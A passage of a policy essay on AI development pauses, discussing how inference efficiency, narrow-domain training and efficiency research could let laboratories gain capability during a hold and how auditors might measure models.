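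To keep cheaper inference from raising capability, a hold would have to limit the computing power used per problem, or test each model with the largest budget anyone could afford to give it. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors measure models, including internal ones, with a general index and some private benchmarks. But the affordable budget grows with every efficiency gain, so if regulators held the best achievable score constant, the laboratory would have to use slightly weaker models each year or accept a cap on computing power per problem.

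A general index can also miss gains in a single field. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that a developer who spent a frontier model's whole training budget on biology could probably make it 10 to 100 times better at biology without using more computing power. The post considers such a model very safe because it would be unlikely to become able to improve itself. But it acknowledges that training on machine-learning research might help with other sciences. If so, developers would want to include it and could accidentally create a self-improving AI.

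Finally, some efficiency research is also capability research. A team that learns to get today's performance from a model half the size has usually learned something about getting better performance from a full-size model. The laboratory may obey the hold and never train that better model, but it will know how to, and the longer it works on efficiency, the bigger the jump in capability it could make when the hold ends.
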